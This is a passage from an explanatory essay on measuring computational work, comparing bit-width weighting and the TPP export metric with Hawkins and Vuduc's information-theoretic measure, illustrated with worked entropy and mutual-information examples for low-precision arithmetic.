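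### Where narrow operations fall short

Poor 4-bit methods can ruin a model. Castro and colleagues adapted Jetfire, a method designed for 8-bit integers, to FP4. After training on 25 tokens per parameter, their small model had a loss of 7.03 with Jetfire, compared with 3.50 with their own method. Another method, LSS, failed in most of their runs. Counting such operations at full value, or even at half, would greatly overstate how much useful training they represent.

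In most of this research, once precision drops below 4 bits, the savings no longer make up for the loss of quality. Even in QuEST, which trained models with 1-bit numbers, 4 bits was slightly better than 3.

Scientific simulation can require far more precision than AI training. If a simulation needs 64-bit results, a single FP4 or FP8 operation is little use on its own. Emulating one 64-bit operation takes about 15 to 87 operations at 8 bits, depending on the method and the chip. A 64-bit operation may therefore be worth dozens of 8-bit operations in a simulation, but hardly more than one when training a language model.

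## How can the amount of work depend on the data?

Suppose a program multiplies numbers in FP64, but its inputs only take the 15 values that FP4 can represent. Weighting operations by bit width counts it as doing 16 times as much work as the same program in FP4. Max Hawkins, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, used this example in an online discussion in 2026 to argue that bit width is not enough to measure work. Both programs have the same few possible results, so in his view the FP64 version is inefficient and should not count as 16 times as much work.

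Hawkins would instead measure how much uncertainty an operation resolves about its output. That amount depends on the runtime data distribution, which is how often each possible input value appears while the program runs. FLOP counts and TPP don't depend on this distribution. Hawkins and Vuduc set out the measure in August 2025, using mathematics that engineers developed for communication.

### Entropy and mutual information

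Shannon (1948) argued in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that an engineer can ignore what a message means and treat it as one selection from a set of possible messages. The equipment has to work for every message in that set. The amount of information depends on how many possible messages there are and how likely each one is.

Shannon measured information in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a single toss of a fair coin resolves. The "bit" in "bit width" is a binary digit, a place that holds a 0 or a 1. A binary digit carries one bit of information only if 0 and 1 are equally likely.

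Learning that an outcome of probability p has occurred provides log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes provide more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) × log₂(1/p(x)).

For a fair coin, each side provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads provides 0.152 bits and tails 3.322, and the entropy is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

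A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because the toss resolves nothing.

Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that learning another removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. X is the full result, which has four equally likely possibilities and an entropy of 2 bits, and Y is the number of heads. If Y is 0 or 2, it settles both coins. If Y is 1, which happens half the time, either coin could be the one that landed heads, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remainder is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 1.5 bits.

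The same calculation works in the other direction:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The number of heads is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The two coins determine the number of heads, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information is again 1.5 bits.

### Computation as a channel

Counting the heads means adding two one-bit numbers. Hawkins and Vuduc treat every operation, including this one, as a channel that carries information from inputs to outputs. Unlike a telephone line, which should deliver its input unchanged, an adder or a multiplier is supposed to change its input.

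The computer first encodes its inputs in some data type, which limits their entropy. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, so its entropy is at most 8 bits, and it reaches 8 only if every value is equally likely. The entropies of independent inputs add up, so two such integers have at most 16 bits in total.

The operation then transforms the inputs, usually losing some information. Different inputs can produce the same result, as with the two coins, and rounding merges results that would otherwise differ. Numbers too large or too small for the format also lose their exact values.

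Finally, the output format also sets a limit. If a chip multiplies two FP4 numbers, each equally likely to be any of the format's 15 values, there are 37 possible products with an entropy of about 4.87 bits. A wide output format preserves all 4.87 bits. If the chip rounds each product to the nearest FP4 value and replaces anything larger than 6 with 6, only about 3.51 bits remain.

Hawkins and Vuduc define the work of an operation as the mutual information between its inputs, taken together, and its output. Most digital operations are deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same output. Once the inputs are known, nothing about the output remains uncertain, so H(Y|X) = 0 and

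I(X;Y) = H(Y).

The work of a deterministic operation is therefore the entropy of its output. A programmer can estimate it by recording how often each result appears while the program runs and calculating the entropy from those frequencies.

In Hawkins's example, if all 15 input values are equally likely, the FP64 program produces the same 37 products in the same proportions as an FP4 program with a wide output format. So each multiplication counts as 4.87 bits of work in both programs.

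### A worked multiplication

Multiplying two 2-bit integers is simple enough to work out in full. Each operand can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 16 possible pairs but only seven different products. The last column of the table is for operands that are 0 with probability 0.7 and 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.1 each.

| Product | Pairs that give it | Probability, uniform operands | Probability, mostly zeros |
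|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7/16 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/16 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2 | 2/16 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/16 | 0.01 |

With uniform, independent operands, the three kinds of row contribute

7/16 × log₂(16/7) + 3 × 2/16 × log₂ 8 + 3 × 1/16 × log₂ 16 = 0.522 + 1.125 + 0.750 ≈ 2.40 bits.

The operands have 4 bits of entropy between them, so about 1.60 bits are lost. Most of the loss comes from products equal to zero, which seven pairs of operands can produce. A product of 2, 3 or 6 leaves only the order of the operands uncertain.

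With mostly zeros, a product is nonzero only if both operands are, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The entropy is

0.91 × log₂(1/0.91) + 3 × 0.02 × log₂ 50 + 3 × 0.01 × log₂ 100 = 0.124 + 0.339 + 0.199 ≈ 0.66 bits.

Both cases use the same circuit, bit width and number of operations, but by this measure the uniform data involve 3.6 times as much work. Part of the difference comes from the inputs, whose combined entropy is 4 bits in the uniform case and 2.71 bits in the other.

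These figures are averages over many multiplications. A single product of 9 provides 4 bits of information when the operands are uniform and 6.64 bits when most operands are zero, because 9 is less likely in the second case. A product of 0 provides 1.19 bits with uniform operands and 0.14 bits with mostly zero operands.

### Earlier measures based on information

The idea of measuring computation in bits of information is much older than current number formats. Hellerman (1972), in *A Measure of Computational Work*, imagined replacing a process with a table of the answers for every possible input, and measured the work as the information in the memory that holds the table. For 2-bit multiplication, the table has 16 entries averaging 2.40 bits each, or about 38 bits in total.

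Such a table grows very quickly with bit width. XOR compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. Its table has 256 entries of 4 bits each for 4-bit numbers and 65,536 entries of 8 bits each for 8-bit numbers, which is 512 times as much information. Under Hawkins and Vuduc's measure, which covers one use of XOR rather than its whole table, the work only doubles from 4 bits to 8.

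Experiments also provide some evidence that entropy is related to the amount of hardware. In *An entropy measure for the complexity of multi-output Boolean functions*, Cheng and Agrawal (1990) studied functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s. They calculated each function's work from the entropy of its input-output description and compared it with the number of literals (appearances of an input or its opposite) in a logic circuit for the function. The relationship was linear across a large number of randomly generated functions. The calculated work fell when some input combinations could have any output. The measure also gave good estimates of circuit size for several standard test circuits with memory, but its relationship to a circuit's delay was not linear.

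However, multiplication has a great deal of structure for a circuit designer to exploit, and random functions have little. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how much circuitry a multiplier needs. The results also don't account for how often particular values appear at runtime.

Hawkins and Vuduc consider their closest predecessor to be a 2012 proposal by Boris Ryabko and Andrey Fionov, who also applied Shannon's channel capacity to computers. That proposal focuses on the instructions a computer can execute, so it does not directly address differences between data types.

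### Constants, comparisons and zeros

If an operation always gives the same output, its mutual information is zero. Hawkins justifies this by arguing that a programmer could replace the operation with a constant without changing anything. This holds whether the inputs are fixed or vary without affecting the result.

The next table shows how much the work varies among operations on the same data. The inputs in every row are two independent 8-bit integers with every value equally likely, so they have 16 bits of entropy.

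| Operation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Addition, with room for every sum | 8.72 |
| Addition, with sums beyond the 8-bit range set to the nearest limit | 7.01 |
| XOR | 8 |
| Testing whether the first number is larger | just under 1 |
| Multiplying the first number by a known 0 | 0 |

Addition produces 511 different sums, but sums near the middle of the range are much more common than sums near the ends, so the entropy is 8.72 bits, below the maximum of log₂ 511, or almost 9. The second row uses signed integers, which run from −128 to 127. About a quarter of the sums reach or pass one of these limits, and the computer stores each of them as −128 or 127. For XOR, all 256 outputs are equally likely.

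A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so it counts for at most 1 bit, even if it reads two 64-bit numbers. It often counts for less. If a program checks for an error that occurs 1% of the time, each check counts for about 0.08 bits.

Zeros count differently depending on whether they are known in advance. Hawkins and Vuduc count no work for multiplying by a zero that the program has marked or that a fixed pattern guarantees, even if the chip performs the multiplication. An incidental zero, which happens to appear in the data, still provides information because the value could have been different. In the example with mostly zeros, each zero operand provides log₂(1/0.7), or about 0.51 bits.

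An operation can still count as work when one operand is known. Multiplying a uniform 2-bit integer by a known 3 gives 0, 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability, which is 2 bits. Multiplying it by a known 1 also gives 2 bits, although the output is a copy of the input. Hawkins and Vuduc accept this consequence and regard communication as a computation that leaves the data unchanged.

Hawkins and Vuduc's measure agrees with TPP, which leaves out the sparse rate, for chips that skip known zeros. The two differ when a chip can't skip the zeros. If half the entries of a matrix are known zeros and the chip multiplies every entry anyway, Hawkins and Vuduc's measure excludes half of the chip's operations, but the chip's TPP stays the same.

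### Noise

Some experimental computers, such as those that calculate with continuous voltages, make random errors. These errors add entropy to the output, so output entropy is no longer a good measure of work. A faulty circuit that ignored its inputs and produced random 64-bit numbers would have an output entropy of 64 bits, but the mutual information between its inputs and output would be zero.

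A coin again provides a simple example. Suppose someone reports the result of a fair toss but gets it wrong 10% of the time. The report is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Even someone who saw the coin would be unsure what the report will be, and that uncertainty, H(Y|X), is 0.469 bits. The report therefore provides

1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

about the toss.

Hawkins and Vuduc give the example of an FP64 operation with a bit error ratio of 5%. If each of the 64 output digits flips independently with that probability, and 0 and 1 are equally likely in every position, each digit carries about 0.714 bits of information. The whole output carries about 45.7 bits, 29% less than it would without errors, although the number of FLOP is the same.

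### Redundant encodings

A format can also waste capacity by using several bit patterns for the same value. Older floating-point designs, for example, reserve many patterns for "not a number" (NaN). Hawkins and Vuduc define a format's encoding efficiency as

η = H / H_max,

where H_max is the entropy if all bit patterns are equally likely and different, and H is the entropy after merging the patterns that mean the same thing.

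The 8-bit format E5M2 has 256 patterns, six of which mean NaN. Merging the six removes

6/256 × log₂ 6 ≈ 0.061 bits,

which leaves 7.939 bits out of 8, or 99.24%.

| Format | NaN patterns | Encoding efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit E2M3, with redundant NaNs | 14 | 86.12% |
| 6-bit E2M3, without redundant NaNs | at most 1 | 100% |
| FP8 (E4M3), if it had the traditional set of NaNs | 14 | 97.40% |
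| FP8 (E5M2) | 6 | 99.24% |
| FP16 | 2,046 | 97.85% |

Positive and negative zero count as different values in these figures. Counting them as one value would reduce the efficiency of FP4, which has no NaNs, from 100% to about 97%.

Designers of low-precision formats have mostly removed the redundant patterns, and an IEEE working group requires exactly one NaN in its draft formats for machine learning. Hawkins and Vuduc suggest reconsidering FP16's NaNs too. Removing redundant patterns from the formats in common use could gain at most a few percent. By comparison, changing the data from uniform to mostly zeros reduced the work in the 2-bit multiplication by 72%.

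### Runtime information and capacity

A measure that depends on the data cannot by itself rate a chip, because the rating would change with every program. Shannon addressed the same problem in communication. A teletype with 32 equally long symbols can transmit 5 bits per symbol, so at n symbols per second its capacity is 5n bits per second. The amount it actually transmits depends on what people send. English text carries less information per symbol because it uses some letters far more often than others.

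Hawkins and Vuduc make the same distinction for computers. Runtime mutual information describes one operation on the data of one program. Compute-channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can produce:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all input distributions p(x).

Capacity depends only on the hardware, so a manufacturer could print it on a specification sheet. Multiplying it by the number of operations per second gives a rate in bits per second, and the rates of independent processing units can be added together.

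For a deterministic operation, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different outputs, because entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely. The 2-bit multiplication has seven possible products, so its capacity is

log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits.

One way to reach this figure is to use only the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3), each equally often. Uniformly distributed operands don't reach it because they produce 0 far more often than 9.

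Hawkins and Vuduc define information efficiency as the runtime mutual information divided by the capacity. For the 2-bit multiplication, it is 85% when the operands are uniformly distributed and 24% when they are mostly zeros.

Each multiplication in the FP64 program that receives only FP4 values has a capacity of about 64 bits, because an FP64 product can be almost any of the 2⁶⁴ bit patterns. The program uses 4.87 bits of that capacity, an information efficiency of about 8%. An FP4 multiplier with a wide output format would do the same work on the same data, but its capacity is log₂ 37, or 5.21 bits, so its efficiency would be about 94%.

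Information efficiency is separate from utilisation. If a chip runs at half its peak rate on data that use 24% of each operation's capacity, it processes 12% of the bits per second that its hardware allows.

Measuring computation in bits also puts it in the same unit as data movement. Engineers use a roofline graph to see whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. Its horizontal axis usually shows FLOP per byte of data moved, so the crossover between the two limits changes with the number format. For the 80-gigabyte A100, the crossover is 153 operations per byte in FP16 and 612 in INT4. Hawkins and Vuduc would instead plot bits of computation per bit of communication. If each multiply-accumulate counts as the combined width of the two numbers it multiplies, the A100's crossover is 306 in both formats.

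### How TPP approximates capacity

Counting the combined width of the operands also reproduces TPP. The derivation takes four steps:

1. A multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, multiplies two operands, A and B. Suppose that each is b bits wide.
2. If every bit pattern is equally likely, each operand has an entropy of b bits.
3. If A and B are independent, their entropies add up to 2b bits.
4. A chip that performs MacTOPS trillion multiply-accumulates per second therefore takes in MacTOPS × 2b trillion bits per second.

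This equals 2 × MacTOPS × b, the formula for TPP. For the H200 in FP16, it is 494.75 × (16 + 16) = 15,832, so the chip's TPP can also be read as 15,832 trillion bits of input per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security included the 2 in TPP because datasheets count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, whereas the derivation from entropy has a 2 because a multiplication has two operands. The formulas give different results when the operands have different widths. For a 4-bit number multiplied by a 16-bit number, TPP uses the wider operand and counts 2 × 16 = 32, while the entropy formula uses the combined width, 4 + 16 = 20.

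To turn the input entropy into an estimate of capacity, Hawkins and Vuduc also take the output into account. Their approximation is

I_max ≈ min(total width of the inputs, total width of the outputs).

It reduces to TPP's weighting only if the inputs are uniformly distributed, and real data seldom are. Trained AI models, for example, tend to have many parameters close to zero. In the 2-bit multiplication with mostly zeros, the operands have a combined entropy of 2.71 bits but a combined width of 4 bits.

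The inputs also have to be independent. If a program squares 2-bit integers, A and B are always equal, so together they have only 2 bits of entropy. The four possible squares, 0, 1, 4 and 9, are then equally likely and also have 2 bits of entropy.

The third assumption is that the output is wide enough to hold the result. AI chips usually satisfy this assumption because they add up narrow products in FP32, but FP64 arithmetic does not.

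| Inputs A and B | Combined width | Width of output | Hawkins and Vuduc's approximation | TPP weight per multiply-accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 128 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| FP16 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| FP16 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| FP8 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| FP4 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 8 |

Under this approximation, an FP64 multiply-accumulate counts eight times as much as an FP4 one with an FP32 result. Under TPP, it would count 16 times as much.

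The table also leaves out C, the running total. With a 32-bit C as a third input, an FP8 multiply-accumulate would take in 48 bits and output 32, so the approximation would give 32 bits instead of 16. It would also give 32 bits for an FP4 operation, so the result would no longer depend on the width of A and B. TPP avoids this because it depends only on the inputs to the multiplication.

Hawkins and Vuduc's approximation takes the smaller of the input and output totals, because the narrowest part of a channel limits what can pass through it. The 2022 export rule instead used the widest input or output. Under the approximation, a multiplication of two 8-bit numbers with a 32-bit result gets no extra credit for its wide output.

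Even if the inputs are uniform and independent and the output is wide enough, the approximation is only an upper bound. It gives 4 bits for a 2-bit multiplication with a 4-bit output, although the exact capacity is 2.81 bits and uniform operands yield 2.40. The approximation is too high because it counts every pair of inputs as if it could lead to a different output, but 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 both give 6, and seven of the 16 pairs give 0.

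## Is information a good measure of computational work?

Mutual information measures how much an operation's output reveals about its inputs, which can differ greatly from how hard the output was to calculate. A computer can copy a large file with almost no arithmetic, or perform billions of operations to answer a yes-or-no question. In 1972, Hellerman proposed an information-based measure of work, the size of a table of answers. *Comments on "A Measure of Computational Work"* (Welch, 1974) described difficulties in applying it.

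### Copying, encrypting and factoring

Under Hawkins and Vuduc's measure, copying a uniformly distributed 8-bit integer counts as 8 bits of work, the same as XORing two such integers. The 2-bit multiplication counts as 2.40 bits, while copying both of its operands would count as 4. No operation can score higher than copying its inputs, because an output can't contain more information about the inputs than the inputs themselves do.

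Hawkins and Vuduc accept that copying counts in full. The best argument for their position is that moving data takes time and energy, often more than arithmetic does, and that a shared unit lets engineers compare the two. This argument is good for measuring how much information a machine handles, but weaker for measuring calculation.

Information is harder to defend as a measure of the work done in encryption. A one-to-one function leaves mutual information unchanged, a theorem that *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) uses to build test cases. Encrypting a 128-bit block with a fixed key is one-to-one, since the recipient must be able to decrypt it. Mutual information therefore counts encrypting the block the same as copying it, however many rounds of scrambling the cipher uses.

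Mutual information is also the same in both directions. Suppose a program picks two different primes from a list of 1,024. There are 523,776 possible pairs, each with its own product, so multiplying the primes counts for about 19 bits, and so does recovering them from the product. But an ordinary computer can multiply two very large primes in a fraction of a second, while no publicly known method lets it factor the product in a practical time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, mention primes and their product as data that look more or less random depending on which comes first. Like the encryption example, this objection to Hawkins and Vuduc's measure is an inference from its definition, not a published criticism of their work.

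One reply is that each step of a factoring program does some work of its own. The total then depends on what counts as one operation.

### Where one operation ends and the next begins

A program can test whether a 64-bit number is prime by dividing it by 2 and by every odd number up to its square root, which can take more than two billion divisions. About 2.3% of 64-bit numbers are prime, so the answer for a random number has an entropy of only 0.16 bits. Counting the test as a single operation therefore gives it about a fiftieth as much work as one XOR of two 8-bit integers. Like a comparison, any program that ends in yes or no counts for at most 1 bit this way. Counting each division separately would instead give more than 60 billion bits for the remainders in a full run.

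A shorter program shows where the difference comes from. It starts with X, a uniformly distributed integer from 0 to 255, and results above 255 wrap around to 0.

| Step | Possible outputs | Information about the step's own input (bits) | Information about X (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | 256 | 8 | 8 |
| Multiply by 3 | 256 | 8 | 8 |
| Test whether the result is at least 128 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The three steps add up to 17 bits, but the whole program counts as 1 bit. If the program also added 1 and then subtracted it again before the test, the sum would rise to 33 bits, but the answer and the count for the whole program would stay the same.

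The whole program can't score higher than its lowest-scoring step. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem about chains in which each stage depends only on the one before. If a step turns two different inputs into the same value, later steps receive only that value, which can't be used to recover which input produced it. In the example, each answer is compatible with 128 starting numbers, and no further calculation on the answer can narrow them down.

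Adding up the steps therefore gives only an upper limit for the whole. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) uses such a limit for hardware that makes errors. If each use of a component can pass at most C bits, m uses can pass at most m × C bits from the input to the final output. The sum is exact when operations run in parallel on independent data, as they do where Hawkins and Vuduc add capacities, but steps in a program usually depend on one another.

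The natural solution is a convention, such as treating each multiply-accumulate as one operation. FLOP counts also need a convention, and the choice changes the total by a factor of two, but it can change a mutual information total by far more. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how NVIDIA's matrix circuits round their results, found that Hopper-generation chips such as the H100 add 16 FP16 products and the running total in a single stage. Under Hawkins and Vuduc's approximation, 16 separate FP16 multiply-accumulates with 32-bit results count for 16 × 32 = 512 bits. The single stage has one 32-bit output, so it counts for at most 32 bits.

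The gap is even larger for a whole matrix product. Two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in FP16 contain 32 million bits, and so does their product in FP32. The whole job therefore counts for at most 32 million bits, while its billion multiply-accumulates, counted separately, come to 32 billion. For n-by-n matrices, the figure for the whole job grows with n², although the standard method takes about 2n³ operations. For large matrices, the approximation therefore measures the data going in and out but omits most of the arithmetic.

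A wide boundary can be an advantage, though. Native FP64 hardware gets credit for 64 bits per multiply-accumulate under the approximation. If each pass counted separately, the FP8 emulation that takes 37 passes would get credit for 37 × 16 = 592 bits, about nine times as much for the same result. Measuring only the final FP64 output gives both methods equal credit, which comes closer to the implementation-independent measure Hawkins and Vuduc want.

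### The running total in a multiply-accumulate

Hawkins and Vuduc's measure matches TPP only for the multiplication in D = A × B + C, without the running total C.

When C and D are 32-bit, the capacity of the full operation is about 32 bits regardless of the width of A and B. This is because D equals C whenever A is zero, so D can take every value in the 32-bit format. The next table applies this to the B200, which performs 1,125 trillion multiply-accumulates per second in FP16 and twice as many each time the width is halved.

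| A and B | Total input width, with C (bits) | Capacity (bits) | TPP weight | B200 capacity (trillion bits per second) | B200 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 64 | 32 | 32 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| FP8 | 48 | 32 | 32 × 1/2 = 16 | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| FP4 | 40 | 32 | 32 × 1/4 = 8 | 144,000 | 36,000 |

Capacity becomes a count of multiply-accumulates, at 32 bits each. The chip can also reach this capacity by multiplying by zero every time, which just copies C to D. Hawkins and Vuduc don't discuss running totals, so this objection too is an inference from their definition.

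One repair could be to leave C out, as TPP does, but nothing in the definition explains why one of the three inputs shouldn't count. A better repair would be to treat C as already known and measure only the information D gives about A and B. Subtracting C from D recovers the product of A and B, as long as rounding hasn't changed it, so the score becomes the entropy of the product. This entropy is at most 5.21 bits for FP4 inputs and rises with the width of A and B, which restores the dependence on width but not TPP's exact weights.

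The figure of 32 bits also depends on the circuit keeping full FP32 precision while it adds. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that when the H100 adds FP16 products, it keeps the 23 fraction bits of FP32 plus two more. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Hopper chips keep only 13 fraction bits for FP8 products. With a sign bit and eight exponent bits, the total is 22, so the capacity in FP8 is probably closer to 22 bits than to 32. NVIDIA documents only a range for the precision of Hopper's FP8 addition, and nothing for the corresponding instructions on the B200 and B300. No one could check a capacity figure on a specification sheet unless the manufacturer disclosed such details.

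### Whose uncertainty counts?

Hawkins describes an operation's work as the uncertainty it resolves about its output. But someone who knows the inputs of a deterministic operation and has unlimited time to calculate is never uncertain about its output. Finzi and colleagues argue that Shannon's theory assumes such an observer, and that this is why it doesn't count the result of a calculation as new information.

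Finzi and colleagues' clearest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. If the seed has 128 bits, a million-bit output has an entropy of at most 128 bits, since there are only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds. But to an observer with limited computing time, the output of a secure generator looks like a million coin tosses. They prove that its entropy for such an observer is close to a million bits.

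AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting only from the rules. If the rules and the random seed are fixed, the run has only one possible outcome, so the mutual information of the program as a whole is zero. The same is true of any deterministic training run on fixed data. Hawkins argues that an operation with a constant output does no work because a programmer could replace it with the constant, but in these cases nobody knows the constant until a computer has calculated it.

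Hawkins and Vuduc can reply that their probabilities describe how often values appear while a program runs, not what anyone believes about them. This makes the measure more objective but creates a problem for predictable sequences. Suppose a loop counter runs repeatedly from 0 to 255, adding 1 each time. All 256 results are equally common, so a tally of outputs gives 8 bits per addition. But anyone who has seen the previous value knows the next one, which gives 0 bits. Since Hawkins and Vuduc give no credit for known zeros, they need a rule for what counts as known, and they can't get that rule from a tally.

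Measuring uncertainty for a limited observer doesn't count computational steps. Finzi and colleagues ran three simple rules for updating a row of 64 cells, 48 times each, and trained language models to predict the results. All three rules took the same amount of computation, but the models quickly learned to predict the results of one and could not predict those of another at all, while the third gave a mixture of predictable and unpredictable results. This doesn't count against Finzi and colleagues' measures, which they designed to judge the value of data, but it shows how weakly information and computation can be related.

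### Measuring it in practice

Counting how often each result appears works well for a single 8-bit output, which has at most 256 values, but it quickly becomes harder as the output gets larger.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method. Without assumptions about the data, N samples can't guarantee with high confidence that the mutual information is larger than about

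2 ln N + 5,

in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. A billion samples give a limit of about 67 bits, enough for one FP64 result. Guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take more than 10¹⁴⁹ samples, and the product of two large matrices can contain millions of bits. A similar limit applies to entropy, so it doesn't help that the work of a deterministic operation equals the entropy of its output.

The limit applies to guarantees, and an estimate can be accurate without one. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator that gave realistic results in their experiments. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, provided that a few underlying variables explain the relationship between inputs and outputs. A matrix product depends on all of its inputs, so it may not meet that condition.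 Foresti and colleagues compared several types of estimator and found that each did best in different situations.

Hawkins and Vuduc respond that practical approximations are enough. Communications engineers face the same difficulty and often report a bit error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong, instead of mutual information. An error rate works for a telephone line because the output should match the input, but Hawkins and Vuduc acknowledge that this isn't true of most computing. Their approximation for computing uses bit widths and ignores the runtime data, so it loses mutual information's main advantage over TPP.

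### Raising the score with random data

Multiplying matrices of uniformly random numbers scores higher than multiplying the uneven values that real programs usually contain. A user could therefore raise a chip's score by giving it random numbers. Hawkins and Vuduc follow Shannon in leaving meaning out of the measure, so they can't exclude such inputs on the grounds that the results are useless.

Pointless multiplications can also inflate a FLOP count, but they require extra operations. Changing the data is enough to raise mutual information. Compute-channel capacity avoids this problem because it depends only on the hardware.

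The physicist Charles Bennett raised a related objection in *Complexity in the Universe*. In looking for a measure of an object's complexity, he rejected the mutual information between its distant parts because trivial processes can produce a lot of it quickly. For example, when a hammer smashes a piece of glass, the broken surfaces match in enormous detail, so the fragments have a large amount of mutual information. His argument concerns parts of an object rather than the inputs and outputs of an operation, but in both cases a large amount of shared information is no evidence of a long calculation.

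### Computer capacity

Another way to apply Shannon's theory is to count the programs that a computer could run. Ryabko (2010), in *Using Information Theory to Study the Efficiency and Capacity of Computers*, proposed to rate a machine from the execution time of its instructions and the speed of its memory. If N(T) is the number of different instruction sequences that take exactly T clock cycles, computer capacity is

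C = lim (log₂ N(T)) / T, as T goes to infinity.

A computer with 64 possible instructions that each take one cycle can run any of 64ᵀ instruction sequences in T cycles, so its capacity is log₂ 64 = 6 bits per cycle. Instructions that differ only in their registers or memory addresses count separately.

Rakitskiy and Ryabko (2020), in *Information Theory as a Means of Determining the Main Factors*, work through a small computer with eight registers, 16 cells of fast memory and 256 cells of main memory. It has 8 × 8 = 64 ways to copy one register to another in one cycle, 64 ways to add in two cycles and 64 ways to multiply in five. Reading memory takes two cycles for the fast cells and seven for the others. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest solution of

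64/X + 64/X² + 64/X⁵ + 128/X² + 2,048/X⁷ = 1,

which is X = 66.871, or 6.06 bits per cycle. Copying between registers would give 6 bits on its own. Without the multiplication instruction, the capacity would still be 6.06, so this measure also gives most of its credit to copying.

Rakitskiy and Ryabko report that computer capacity agrees well with standard speed tests. They calculate 42.0 bits per cycle for Intel's Pentium III and 39.7 for its successor, the Pentium 4, and suggest that Intel could have seen from these figures that the newer design was a dead end. However, Intel designed the Pentium 4 to run at higher clock speeds, and a clock only 6% faster would have made up the difference.

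Computer capacity also doesn't correct for bit width. If an FP4 and an FP64 multiplication take the same time and can use the same number of registers, they contribute equally to capacity.

### Logical depth

Bennett's preferred measure, logical depth, is based on the number of steps it plausibly took to produce an object. In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Bennett (2018) explains that an object is deeper if the shortest program that outputs it takes longer to run. A long row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program is essentially a copy of the string. The second million digits of π may be deep because the known short programs for them are slow.

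The full definition also considers programs that are not the shortest. A standard computer running random programs has some probability of producing a given object. The object is t deep with b bits of confidence if programs that finish within t steps account for less than 2⁻ᵇ of that probability, or less than one part in 1,024 when b = 10.

Logical depth avoids two of the problems with mutual information, because copying an object barely changes its depth and random data have almost none. But it still fails for a yes-or-no search. A very short program can print "yes", so the answer is shallow even if finding it took a year.

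Depth is also impractical for rating chips. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) explains that proving an object deep can take exponential effort and that nobody can prove an object shallow. The number of steps also depends on the reference computer. In an example from Bennett, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t, so 1,000 steps on the second become about a million on the first. We can't use a measure that varies this much to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count twice as much as a 4-bit one.

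### Counting finished tasks

A simpler option is to count results, such as images classified or tokens processed. This avoids most boundary problems, and copying or noise adds to the count only if it helps finish a task.

Hawkins calls such measures application-specific and wants one that works for any program. Task counts can mislead even within one application. A language model with one billion parameters needs about two billion FLOP to process a token, and one with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion, but both are counted as processing one token. There is also no obvious way to convert between tokens, images and steps in a weather simulation.

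### The case against any single number

Two researchers argued in a 2026 online post that the search for a general measure is a mistake. They pointed out that even well-optimised AI programs typically use only 35% to 50% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and that newer designs have different bottlenecks. Chips such as Groq's keep their working memory on the processor and have no separate high-bandwidth memory, so they score zero on a measure of that memory's speed. Yet Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes per second, which the researchers put at roughly 15 times the B200's rate. They proposed a separate model for each type of chip, covering its design, its manufacture and how companies deploy it.

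Some of these differences don't rule out a general measure. According to Hawkins and Vuduc, the location and speed of memory affect how close a program gets to a chip's capacity but don't change the unit of work.

The effects of bit width are a stronger argument against a single number, because no single weight can match them all. Relative to a BF16 operation, an FP8 operation would need a weight of one half to reflect data movement, one quarter to reflect multiplier size, and 0.97 to reflect usefulness in Kim and colleagues' run with 429 million parameters.

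Separate models for each type of chip would help forecasters predict how quickly each type will improve, but determining which of two different chips is more powerful would still require a common unit. Someone has to decide whether that unit should reflect data movement, circuitry or useful results.

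## What do measurements on real data show?

The values a program processes can affect how well its data compress, how much power the chip draws, how much work the hardware can skip and how many operations the program performs. These effects are separate, and they don't all vary with the data's entropy. For example, a lossless compressor can shrink a typical language model by about a third, but multiplying its parameters still takes the same number of operations.

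### How much information model weights contain

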